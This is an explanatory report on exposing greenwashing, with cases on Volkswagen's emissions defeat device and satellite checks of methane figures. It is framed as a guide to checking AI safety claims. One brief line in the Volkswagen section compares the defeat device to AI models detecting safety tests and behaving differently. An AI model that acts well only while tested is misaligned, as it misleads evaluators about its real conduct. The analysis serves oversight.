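# How greenwashing has been exposed, and what that means for checking AI safety claims

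## What greenwashing is and what it takes to expose it

Greenwashing is presenting a company, product or fund as better for the environment than the evidence supports. It can take the form of an airline's "carbon neutral" flight, an eco-label on a sack of coal, or an investment fund that its managers call sustainable but run much like any other. According to figures cited in EEB's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a September 2026 press release from a federation of environmental groups, three out of four products in European shops carry a green claim, and more than half of those claims are vague, misleading or unfounded.

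Koch and Denner (2025), two communication researchers at the University of Mainz, collected 646 definitions of greenwashing from 332 journal articles. Most describe some kind of deception, and 39 percent mention a gap between what an organisation says and what it does, but only 11 percent mention intent. Koch and Denner also leave intent out of their own definition, under which an organisation greenwashes when it portrays itself, its products or its processes as greener than they are, through information that is false, vague, irrelevant or selective. This makes greenwashing easier to expose, because an outsider can compare a claim with the evidence but usually needs the company's own documents to show that managers meant to deceive.

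Seele and Gatti (2017), in *Greenwashing Revisited*, take the minority view that greenwashing exists only once somebody outside the organisation has alleged it. They distinguish it from "false greenwashing", where the critics are wrong, and from "potential greenwashing", where the message misleads but nobody has complained yet. Taken literally, this definition has the odd result that a misleading message becomes greenwashing only when someone exposes it. Fewer than 2 percent of the definitions in Koch and Denner's sample mention an accusation. The category of false greenwashing is still worth keeping, because critics do make mistakes and a company's denial is sometimes true.

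The word's origin is less certain than most accounts suggest. NRDC's *What Is Greenwashing?* repeats the usual story, that the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined it in a 1986 essay after a hotel in Fiji asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, a request that also cut the hotel's laundry bill. But Merriam-Webster's *greenwash* entry notes that no online reference says where the essay appeared, or whether it was published at all. It dates the noun to 1987, as does the Oxford English Dictionary entry transcribed in a landscape blog post, Gardenvisit's *The Oxford English Dictionary offers this useful definition of greenwash (n)*. Westerveld may well have used the word first, but the OED's earliest quotation is from September 1987, when the botanist David Bellamy complained of people who created "environmental 'greenwash'" while commissioning nuclear power stations.

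Bellamy added that the greenwash had produced some very good nature reserves. The reserves were real, just as reusing a towel does save water. TerraChoice, a marketing firm that assessed thousands of North American products, called this pattern the "hidden trade-off", in which a seller advertises one green attribute and leaves out the larger damage. *Green Washing* lists it among the firm's "seven sins". Much greenwashing is like this, and checking the stated fact alone will not catch it.

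Writers have since added "-washing" to other words. Safety-washing is presenting an AI company or system as safer, or more devoted to safety, than the evidence supports. Two research papers, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and *Safetywashing* (2024), apply the word in particular to developers who misrepresent gains in capability as gains in safety. This report returns to safety-washing after the environmental cases, which are older and much better documented.

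### Four kinds of claim

How to show that a green claim is wrong depends on the type of claim. If a gas company reports leaking 0.2 percent of the methane it handles, it has stated a physical quantity, which someone with the right instrument can measure even if no one has recorded it. People may then dispute whether the instrument was accurate, whether the day was typical, or whether the gas came from the company's well or a neighbour's. These disputes can be hard, but more data will usually settle them.

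A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air or removed from it. When a forest project issues the credit, its worth depends on what would have happened to the trees without the project. Anyone can check that the forest is still standing, but people can only estimate what would have happened otherwise, so the most a critic can do is show that the seller's estimate is a bad one. *No End in Sight?*, a review of greenwashing research (Montgomery, Lyon and Barg, 2023), cites studies of companies that used the threat of felling a forest to claim credits for leaving it alone.

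Other claims describe conduct. A fund manager who tells clients that the firm screens every investment against environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria is describing what its staff do. Satellites and laboratories can't check that, because the evidence is in emails, spreadsheets and committee minutes, and in the memories of people who worked there. Outsiders often fail to check even when they could. A review by Montgomery and colleagues cites research on investors who had large sums at stake but did not read far enough to learn whether a company had granted its chief executive the stock options it had announced. Customers can also learn very little from a description of conduct that is accurate. Companies certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems, do have such a system, but several studies in the same review found few accompanying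 cuts in emissions.

A promise, such as net zero emissions by 2050, is the hardest kind of claim to expose, because nothing that happens this year can make it false. Montgomery and colleagues call the abuse of such promises "futurewashing". They describe a study of 24,098 carbon targets set by 2,438 companies. Companies often said they had met a target when their own disclosed emissions implied otherwise. They also regularly changed the terms of their targets from one year to the next, and most of the changes made the targets less ambitious. Before the deadline, an outsider can test whether a company has a plan and is following it.

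European law now takes roughly that approach. The Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive took effect on 27 September 2026, and Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, describes it as stricter and more prescriptive than its predecessor. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Are you ready to empower consumers for the green transition* (2026), a slogan like "carbon neutral by 2030" may count as misleading unless the company has made public and verifiable commitments, has a plan with measurable, dated targets, and submits to regular checks by an independent third party. A critic can check for each of these now, without waiting for 2030. The directive is blunter about claims that rest on counterfactuals, and bans companies from calling a product carbon neutral because of offsets from outside the product's own value chain, however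 good the offsets are.

Real advertisements mix these kinds of claim. "Carbon neutral flight" combines a quantity (the fuel burned) with a counterfactual (the offsets), and a critic may find the fuel figure sound and the offsets worthless. Once outsiders learn to check one kind of claim, companies can also switch to another that outsiders have not learned to check. *No End in Sight?* shares two of its three authors with a 2015 review that foresaw the end of greenwashing. News stories on the subject then rose from about 700 in 2020 to more than 2,300 in 2021, centred on net-zero pledges and ESG investing. *No End in Sight?* treats it as plausible that companies answered the earlier backlash with new forms of greenwashing. This is a guess about motive, though the timing fits.

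### What an exposure needs

A successful exposure seems to need four things: a claim specific enough to be false, evidence the company does not control, a body that will hear the case, and a consequence. This list is a way to read the cases rather than an established theory, and it is mainly useful for finding where an exposure stalled.

Vague claims protect a company from the outset. When critics sued the bottled-water company BlueTriton over its environmental claims, NRDC reports, the company defended them as "non-actionable puffery", meaning talk too loose for anyone to rely on or sue over. European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources*, a trade body's summary of the European Commission's guidance, explains that under the new directive, words like "green" and "eco-friendly" are generally off limits unless the seller can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance, so a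 critic in Europe no longer has to establish what "eco-friendly" meant before complaining about it.

Independent evidence matters because customers have so little of their own. A shopper can find out whether a detergent cleans, but not what the factory emitted while making it. Economists call products with such hidden qualities credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word. Labels and ratings are meant to provide this information, but almost half of the 230 ecolabels in the EU have very weak verification or none, according to figures cited by the EEB. Better schemes have problems too. Montgomery and colleagues describe builders who collected points under LEED, a certificate for green buildings, without reducing emissions, which was the programme's goal. When a company supplies the data or can work to the scoring rules, the certificate may reflect how good the company is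 at getting certified.

A claim misleads only if what its audience takes from it differs from the facts, so exposing it requires evidence of both. In Poland, the legal charity ClientEarth challenged an eco-label on coal for home heating. It commissioned laboratory tests of the coal and polling on what the label led people to believe. The polling was necessary because laboratory tests could establish only the facts about the coal.

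Good evidence is useful only if someone can enforce a law against the claim. An EU directive works through national law, and Sandrin-Deforge (2026) reports, in *EU Commission pushes for transposition of the EmpCo Directive on environmental claims*, that on 28 May 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against 20 member states that had missed the March deadline for adopting the directive. A consumer's chances of challenging an advertisement could therefore depend on the country where it ran. The official guidance, the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), opens with a warning that its views are preliminary and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority. In *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, Gros (2026) argues that only half of the EU's planned two-part system survived, so companies face a ban on unfounded claims without a clear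 procedure for proving a sound one. That is awkward for honest companies, and it leaves judges to decide case by case how much proof is enough.

The consequences of exposure range from bad press to a fine or a lost lawsuit. ClientEarth complained about BP's advertising under the guidelines for multinational companies set by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In June 2020 it learned that the complaint would have gone forward if BP had not already committed to ending the campaign. ClientEarth calls this a precedent, but it is a modest one because the advertisements stopped without a ruling on whether they had misled anyone. Exposure can also harm companies whose green claims are true. Scot Case of TerraChoice, quoted in *Green Washing*, worried that shoppers might become too sceptical to believe any green claim, and that companies that had done the work would then no longer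 be rewarded for it.

### Who does the exposing

The people who expose greenwashing differ mainly in what they have access to. Scientists have instruments and statistical methods, so they are strongest on physical quantities and on counterfactuals, where the dispute is over whose estimate is better. They can rarely say what managers knew, but insiders can, because they have attended the meetings and seen the spreadsheets. Insiders may be the only way to check a claim about conduct, though each usually knows only one department and may lose a career by talking.

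Regulators and courts can compel companies to cooperate. A regulator can demand documents from a company and, in many countries, fine it, but only within the field the legislature gave it. A court can order disclosure, hear witnesses under oath, and issue a judgment that binds the company, but only after somebody sues.

Campaign groups often expose greenwashing. They have no powers of compulsion, but they can choose a target, pay for tests and pursue a case for years. In Germany they can also sue over misleading advertising. One German group, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, said in *DUH begrüßt neue EU-Richtlinie EmpCo gegen Greenwashing* that it would keep spot-checking companies and products and take legal action over breaches. Journalists can protect a source's identity, compare documents and data from people who have never met, and publish the result without first satisfying a court's rules of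 evidence. Their record is mixed, though. Montgomery and colleagues cite work suggesting that much of the financial press covered the rise of ESG investing with more enthusiasm than scrutiny.

Investors have access that campaigners lack. They can question directors, put resolutions to a vote, sell their shares, and in some countries sue if a misleading statement cost them money. They also have a reason not to look too closely, since a fund that holds a company's shares gains nothing by showing that the company's green reputation is undeserved. One study in *No End in Sight?*, based on 119 interviews with employees of 12 companies, found that specialists in a subject were better than generalists at telling real achievement from lip service, and that people with an interest in believing the good news were worse at it. Expertise and independence are both scarce, and the same person does not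 always have both.

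## Volkswagen's "clean diesel" and the road test that contradicted it

Volkswagen spent years advertising its diesel cars in the United States as "clean diesel". According to the Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesels there, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. The main excess pollutant was nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs and help form smog. Although "clean" is a vague word, the law limited the cars at the centre of this case to 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre in the official test. Outsiders could check the cars' NOx emissions without the company's help, as they can now check methane emissions by satellite.

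### Why regulators tested cars on rollers

Manufacturers could sell a car only after it had passed a test on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American schedule, the FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops and covers 17.8 kilometres in about 31 minutes.

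There are good reasons to test cars this way. Traffic, weather and hills vary from one drive to the next, so road results are hard to compare, and a manufacturer whose car failed could blame the conditions. *How They Did It*, a study of the Volkswagen software by Contag, Li and colleagues, adds that regulators publish the test conditions so that an independent party can repeat the test fairly. But publication also gives manufacturers an exact, second-by-second description of the test.

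American regulators had little reason to test cars on the road. Their rules required road measurements for heavy vehicles but not for passenger cars, as Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) noted in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, the report that led regulators to investigate Volkswagen.

### The road study

The study grew out of road tests in Europe, in which diesel cars had emitted on average four to seven times the NOx limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted comparable figures for American diesels. Its officials expected good news because American limits were tougher, according to Reuters' *VW's clean diesel strategy unraveled by outside emissions tests*. The ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University. Their conference slides (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) list a proposed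 budget of about $194,000 and an award of about $69,000.

The engineers used a portable emissions measurement system that travelled in the car. A pipe attached to the tailpipe held a flow meter and a probe. The probe drew some of the gas through a heated line, which prevented condensation, to an analyser that recorded the NOx concentration ten times a second. Multiplying the concentration by the exhaust flow gives the mass of NOx, and dividing that by the distance driven gives grams per kilometre, the unit used for the legal limit. A separate petrol generator powered the equipment so that it would not add load to the car's engine.

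Thompson and colleagues tested three diesels, which they identified only by letter. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that two were Volkswagens, and Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015) names them as a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat. Both Volkswagens had the same two-litre engine, but the Jetta removed NOx with a trap that stores the gas and needs regular clearing with a richer fuel mixture, while the Passat injected urea into the exhaust to break the gas down. The third car, a heavier model from another manufacturer, also used urea.

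The engineers drove the cars on a highway, through three city centres and up a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. Here are the average results as multiples of the American limit, calculated from the figures that Thompson and colleagues give in grams per kilometre:

| Test | Jetta | Passat | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
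| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | not driven |
| City, San Francisco | not driven | 19 | 1.2 |
| Official cycle on rollers | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |

Instrument error can't explain gaps of this size. The engineers had checked the portable system against the equipment in the California regulator's laboratory, and for the Passat the portable system read 0.015 grams per kilometre while the laboratory read 0.018. The cars weren't broken either, since a scan found no fault codes and both Volkswagens comfortably passed the official cycle. On a trip of almost 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit, but they fell below it on flat stretches with the cruise control at about 120 km/h. Its emissions controls could evidently keep it within the limit, at least in easy conditions.

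The engineers did not know why the emissions controls so often failed on the road. They suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be injecting less urea so that owners could refill the urea tank less often. They also warned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesels in general. But two of those cars had passed in the laboratory and failed badly on every road route, and Volkswagen now had to explain the difference.

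### From the report to the admission

After the report, dated May 2014, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) and the EPA raised the findings with Volkswagen. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to update the cars' software. CARB started retesting updated cars in May 2015 and found that the recall had made little difference to their NOx emissions on the road. Its engineers also ran a test on the rollers that was not part of any official procedure. They repeated one phase of the standard cycle many times, and NOx emissions rose as the test went on.

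The regulators could also block sales of Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, because each new model year needed a certificate. They told the company they would not issue one until it explained the emissions. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation, and both agencies opened investigations, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

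The admission came sixteen months after the report. The university could measure the gap without Volkswagen's cooperation, but it could not make the company explain it. The threat to the 2016 models probably did more to produce the admission than further measurement would have.

### How the software recognised a test

Contag and colleagues later reconstructed the mechanism from the engine software and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. Bosch, a parts supplier, provided the engine's computer and wrote its code, and Volkswagen set the values for each model. One function, innocuously named "acoustic condition", output 1 for a test and 0 for normal driving. Other parts of the program used this output to choose between two sets of engine settings.

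When the driver started the engine, the program checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide that almost any start qualified, so the car normally set off with the test settings on. The program then tracked how long the car had been moving and how far it had gone. For each test schedule, it stored two curves showing the shortest and longest distances a car on that schedule could have covered at each moment. If the car's distance fell outside the range between the curves, the program ruled out that schedule for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every schedule, it switched to the road settings.

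Early versions of the program had no curves. Later ones had seven pairs of curves and then ten. Some of the newer pairs were loose, and one fitted ten different official cycles. To compensate, the program also checked the steering wheel, and ruled out those cycles if the wheel was held more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second. Drivers do this at almost every street corner but have no need to on rollers.

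The road settings could change how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust it recirculated. Recirculating exhaust lowers NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the car's particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles under normal load, although the standard required 120,000. Recirculating less exhaust on the road would have protected the filter but increased NOx. The EPA puts the resulting NOx emissions at up to 40 times the legal limit.

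The program only had to avoid treating a test as ordinary driving, because the car would then fail the regulator's test. Starting every trip in test mode made that mistake unlikely. If the program treated a quiet drive as a test, the car just ran clean for a while.

### What a recognisable test measures

A laboratory test matters because it is supposed to show how a car behaves outside the test. If the car can detect the test, the result shows only how it behaves while being tested, and better laboratory instruments do not fix this. Safety tests of AI models have the same problem when the models can detect that they are being tested.

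Simpler methods than Volkswagen's unusually elaborate software can also work. General Motors set Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 to burn a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Official tests at the time were run with it off, so the excess didn't show up. General Motors paid an $11 million fine. In the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found what they regard as a defeat device that relied on little more than a timer. The car cleared its NOx trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about the length of a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test.

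One remedy is to inspect the software. Contag and colleagues built a program that searches engine code for Volkswagen's paired curves, and it flagged 406 of 926 versions as containing a potential defeat device. But they knew what to look for, and they had documents that manufacturers do not normally release. The Fiat's code contained no such curves, so the same search would have missed it.

Testers can also make the test less predictable. Even before the scandal, a European Commission working group was considering random driving schedules on rollers as well as road tests with portable equipment. Random speeds would defeat software that recognizes the test by comparing the drive with a stored curve, though perhaps not software that checks the steering wheel. A road test removes more of the clues at once, and it can catch a device that nobody has thought of, because the tester only has to measure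 the exhaust emissions.

Road results are harder to interpret, however. On the highway route, the Jetta emitted 0.41 grams per kilometre on one run and 0.81 on the other. The higher run included rush-hour traffic and a cleaning cycle of the particulate filter, and Thompson and colleagues could not separate the two effects. This uncertainty hardly matters when a car emits 14 times the limit, but it would matter a great deal at 1.2 times. Road tests are therefore best used alongside laboratory tests. Kirill Levchenko, who co-wrote the software study, says in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that laboratory testing on a dynamometer is "just not enough anymore". A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks.

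### The advertising case and the cost

The EPA pursued Volkswagen under the Clean Air Act for cheating on the certification test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the American law against deceiving consumers, dealt separately with the advertising. It sued in March 2016, alleging that Volkswagen had falsely promoted the cars as low-emission in a campaign that included Super Bowl commercials. Besides calling its diesels "clean", the company had said that they cut NOx by 90 percent. Volkswagen had by then admitted to the software, so the FTC had largely avoided the hardest part of an ordinary greenwashing case, which is establishing the facts behind the slogan.

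In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to settlements worth up to $14.7 billion over the two-litre cars, including about $10 billion for owners and lessees. Owners could sell their cars back at their pre-scandal value or keep them and wait for an approved repair, and they received cash in either case. The EPA reports that in January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. By July 2026 Volkswagen had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to the Norwegian news report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* in Teknisk Ukeblad. Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

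### The English trial

Owners of other makes have found it harder to win. In England, about 1.6 million people have brought claims against diesel manufacturers. The first main trial opened in October 2025 with 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. Volkswagen was not a defendant, according to Just Auto. On 10 July 2026, Lady Justice Cockerill rejected most of the allegations. The claimants' solicitors, Leigh Day (2026), say three vehicles had prohibited devices, one from Mercedes and two from Peugeot-Citroën.

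The result depended on what counts as a defeat device. The American definition covers equipment that makes emissions controls less effective in normal driving, with some exceptions, and Contag and colleagues describe the European wording as very similar. The summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) sets out a narrower reading, in which a device must sense some feature of the test and its purpose must be to make the controls work better when it senses that feature. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. Both sides accepted that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory.

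This makes outside measurement much less useful in an English court. A portable system can show that a car emits more on the road, but not that its software was built to sense a test. The judge found that even if her definition was wrong, most of the allegations would still fail, partly because the claimants had not proved that the challenged settings made the controls less effective. Analysis on paper would usually need test data to support it, and no method for isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory. Even so, under the broader definition she would have made findings against all five lead manufacturers.

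The judgment did establish that individual owners can sue over a breach of the emissions rules. The High Court scheduled a further trial for October 2026 to decide remedies. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals on the points they lost. The claimants' lawyers said in Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) that they would ask the Court of Appeal for permission to challenge the ruling.

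## Satellites that check oil and gas companies' methane figures

Engineers only had to get hold of Volkswagen's cars to expose the company. Methane leaks are harder for outsiders to check, because the gas is invisible and the wells, tanks and compressors it leaks from are mostly on remote private land. Methane is the main component of natural gas, and over 20 years it warms the planet about 80 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The claim that natural gas is a cleaner fuel than coal therefore depends heavily on how much escapes before anyone burns it. For a long time outsiders had little evidence to compare with the industry's own estimates, but satellites now let them measure leaks without visiting the site.

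### Why companies calculated their methane

Companies have traditionally calculated their methane emissions instead of measuring them. A company counts its valves, pumps, tanks and other equipment, multiplies each count by an emission factor, and adds up the results. The emission factor is an average leak rate that researchers measured on a sample of similar equipment, sometimes many years earlier. This method made sense when the alternative was sending someone with an instrument to every well, and it lets a regulator check the arithmetic.

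Calculations based on average leak rates miss the few sites that leak far more than the average. Suppose a company has 1,000 tanks and the emission factor is one kilogram an hour per tank, so its calculated emissions are 1,000 kilograms an hour. If a hatch sticks open on one tank and lets out another 1,000 kilograms an hour, the real emissions double but the calculated figure stays the same. It also stays the same when the company closes the hatch, so the company gets no credit for the repair. EESI, an American energy policy institute, estimates that a small number of "super-emitter" facilities produce up to 60 percent of US methane emissions.

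A company can therefore follow the rules exactly and still report far too little methane. It may also have some room to choose a lower figure. *Emissions dissonance*, a King's College London working paper (Lepere, Maso and colleagues, 2025), points out that regulators and standard-setters accept several calculation methods and sets of emission factors, which can give significantly different totals for the same equipment.

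### From sunlight to a leak rate

Methane absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths. Sunlight passes down through the air, reflects off the ground and travels up to the satellite, where an instrument splits it by wavelength. The more methane along the path, the less light arrives at those wavelengths. Analysts use the missing light to calculate how much methane is above each patch of ground. They then subtract the amount above nearby ground outside the plume, because air always contains some methane.

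This gives the weight of the extra gas in the air, and analysts need the wind speed to turn it into a rate. Suppose a plume holds 100 kilograms of extra methane and stretches for one kilometre in a wind of two metres a second. The gas takes 500 seconds to travel that distance, so the source must be releasing 100 kilograms in that time, or 720 kilograms an hour. If the wind was actually three metres a second, the rate would be 1,080 kilograms an hour. Analysts often take the wind speed from a weather model because they have no instrument at the site, and any error in it causes a proportional error in the leak rate.

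Some satellites detect individual large plumes. The two Tanager satellites, which the company Planet Labs developed with the non-profit Carbon Mapper, take images detailed enough for analysts to trace a plume to a particular site. The second was launched on 1 October 2026, according to Pollution Online's *Tanager 2 Launch To Scale Up Carbon Mapper's Methane Impact* (2026). These instruments miss small leaks, and an oil field may have thousands.

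Other satellites measure total methane emissions from a whole basin, a region of oil and gas fields with the same geology. One of these, MethaneSAT, mapped emissions in squares about four kilometres across, over a strip at least 220 kilometres wide. Analysts used a computer model of the wind to work out which pattern of emissions on the ground would best explain the methane in the air. The resulting map includes small leaks, but one square can contain several companies' wells, so the map seldom shows who is responsible.

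### How accurate the satellites are

In 2025 a team from Stanford University tested the satellites by releasing known amounts of methane from a site in the Arizona desert. The team timed 481 releases to match passes by 11 satellites (Heath, 2026, *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test*). Fifteen research groups in nine countries then independently analysed the images, judging whether each one showed a plume and how large the release was. An earlier test used 82 releases (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024, *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*).

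The results, published in *Nature* in October 2026, depended on the type of instrument. On clear days, instruments designed for methane detected 92 to 100 percent of the plumes, according to *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026), a press release on the German science news service idw. Instruments adapted from other purposes detected 62 to 88 percent, and general-purpose land scanners 29 to 37 percent. With few clouds and a moderate wind, the satellites reliably detected releases of about 50 to 200 kilograms an hour. Analyses that relied on AI produced 79 percent false alarms, so the reliability of a detection depends on who examined the image as well as which satellite took it.

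Adam Brandt, the study's senior author, said the results should give regulators and methane producers a lot of confidence. That seems right for detecting large leaks, but the estimates of their size were rougher. Most were off by up to 50 percent in either direction, though the overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out, so an average over hundreds of plumes is much more reliable than the figure for any one of them. A company accused based on a single image could reasonably dispute the size of the leak, but it would find it harder to deny the leak itself if a dedicated methane instrument took the image on a clear day.

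### What MethaneSAT found

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group, launched MethaneSAT in March 2024. According to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*, the satellite cost $88 million and was the first spacecraft owned by an environmental non-profit. Between May 2024 and June 2025, it collected data on 45 regions that account for about half of the world's onshore oil and gas production.

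Emissions across these regions were about 50 percent higher than in two widely used inventories, the EPA's and a global one. According to MethaneSAT, emissions were three times the inventory figures in basins where gas supplied at least a fifth of the energy produced, but 30 percent below them in basins that produced mostly oil. Errors in both directions suggest that emission factors are unreliable for particular places, and not simply a way to hide methane.

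Researchers at GHGSat, a company that sells satellite measurements of individual sites, also found that the inventories are less accurate for smaller areas. In a Space.com article, *Private satellites pinpoint methane emissions from oil, gas and coal facilities worldwide*, GHGSat's Dylan Jervis says satellite and inventory figures agree moderately for whole countries but very little for squares about 20 kilometres across.

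The largest emissions were in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, which MethaneSAT's first results estimated at 410 tonnes an hour, about four times the EPA's figure. Rob Jackson, a Stanford earth scientist who was not involved, told Inside Climate News that the findings were consistent with more than a decade of research. But he criticised releasing a single figure for each basin with no range of uncertainty. A peer-reviewed paper by Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*, later gave ranges for six regions. It estimated the Permian's emissions at 408 tonnes an hour, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 303 to 516. Even the low end of that range is about three times the EPA's figure.

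One of the paper's referees also questioned whether data from only 33 passes over about a year could represent an annual average. The referee noted that Williams and colleagues used existing inventories to estimate how much of the methane came from oil and gas and how much from other sources. This is awkward in a study meant to check the inventories, though it should matter less in a place like the Permian, where the oil and gas industry dominates.

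EDF lost contact with the satellite on 20 June 2025 and later learned that it had lost power. The satellite was meant to last five years, according to EHN's *New satellite designed to track methane emissions goes dark in orbit*. Its data cover little more than one year, so they can't show whether a basin has become cleaner or whether a company has kept its promise to cut methane.

### Turning tonnes into a percentage

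Companies usually state their methane targets as an intensity, meaning the share of the gas they produce that escapes. An earlier aircraft survey by EDF, covering large parts of 12 American basins, found emissions of about 860 tonnes an hour, or 7.5 million tonnes a year. The gas that these areas produced in a year contained roughly 470 million tonnes of methane, so the intensity was about 1.6 percent.

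Under the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter, 56 companies, including ExxonMobil, Shell and Aramco, have pledged to reach a methane intensity of 0.2 percent by 2030. At that intensity, the surveyed areas would emit about 107 tonnes of methane an hour, an eighth of what the survey found. None of the 45 regions that MethaneSAT observed met the target. Their intensities ranged from about 0.6 percent to more than 20 percent.

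These percentages depend on the denominator. MethaneSAT's team divided by the gas that companies sold. Jackson pointed out that oil producers often burn off gas they can't sell, so they sell less than they produce. If a field burns half its gas, dividing by sales instead of by production doubles its intensity. The team also divided by the combined energy from oil and gas, and still no region met the target.

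These measurements show how far most of the industry is from the target. They don't show that the companies in the charter have broken their pledge, because those companies have until 2030 and a basin's total includes companies that never signed. When Inside Climate News asked for comment, the American Petroleum Institute did not dispute the measurements. It said the industry was working to meet rising energy demand while reducing methane emissions, and would keep working with the Trump administration on "a balanced approach".

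### Comparing plumes with what companies reported

Basin totals show that inventories are wrong but are weak evidence about any one company's honesty. To judge that, critics have to compare a measurement with something the company itself reported.

In October 2026 two campaign groups, Earthworks and the Gas Leaks Project, tried this in the New Mexico part of the Permian. They took publicly available satellite detections from January 2025 to April 2026 and linked 166 large plumes to 121 facilities. They then looked for the same events in the reports that operators had filed with the state. Big Gas Polluters' *New Data Shows How New Mexico Can Leverage Satellites* (2026) summarises the results:

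- Among plumes from facilities with air permits, only 2 percent overlapped with an excess-emissions event that the operator had reported.
- Among plumes from facilities that reported venting and flaring (releasing gas or burning it off), only 10 percent fell on a day when the operator reported a significant event.
- Of the facilities that filed monthly totals, 47 percent reported venting no gas at all at these locations for the whole month.

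Both groups campaign against gas pollution. The first two results have possible innocent explanations, such as that some releases were too short or too small for the operator to have to report them. The monthly zeros are harder to explain. If the groups identified the right site, the operator either failed to notice a very large release, left it out, or classed it as something other than venting. Failing to notice may be common, since an operator that calculates its emissions rather than measuring them has little reason to notice a leak, but the reported zero would still be wrong.

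Lepere and colleagues compared the greenhouse gas emissions that whole companies reported for 2022 with estimates from Climate Trace, a non-profit project that combines satellite data with other sources. They matched 279 companies by name. Of these, 75 had reported at least 20 percent less than Climate Trace estimated, and for the median company in this group the estimate was about three and a half times the reported figure. Forty-seven of the 75 were energy companies, including Occidental Petroleum and Diamondback Energy. Thirty-five of the 75 had said an auditor checked their sustainability reporting.

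This comparison is less reliable than the New Mexico one. Lepere and colleagues call the Climate Trace figures "observed", but the oil and gas figures come in part from engineering models, so the study partly compares one calculation with another. The figures also cover all greenhouse gases, not just methane. Another 175 companies reported at least 20 percent more than Climate Trace estimated, which Lepere and colleagues attribute to sites missing from the Climate Trace data. Missing sites can't explain why the other 75 companies reported so little, but the way emissions are divided among owners might. The study splits a site's emissions among its part-owners, whereas many companies report everything from the sites they operate and nothing from sites that others run. The researchers checked the 75 companies' figures by hand against their published reports and found only three small discrepancies.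 The companies therefore probably did report the low numbers, but it is less certain that Climate Trace's higher estimates are right.

Some producers sell "certified gas", which comes with a grade meant to assure buyers that little methane leaked during production. Auditors using the standard run by MiQ, a non-profit certifier, grade a producer's operations from A to F, and an A requires methane intensity of 0.05 percent or less. Such grades could become more valuable because the European Union and Japan are bringing in rules that could impose fees on imported gas with high methane emissions.

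Satellites are poorly suited to confirming a grade A. A large facility that produced 100 tonnes of methane an hour could lose 50 kilograms an hour and keep its A. That is at the bottom of the range that satellites reliably detected in the Arizona test, so an image with no plume is weak evidence that a site deserves its A. Repeated large plumes at a certified site would be good reason to doubt its grade, but a single plume would not show that the grade was wrong, because the grade describes average performance over a longer period.

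### What a single image leaves out

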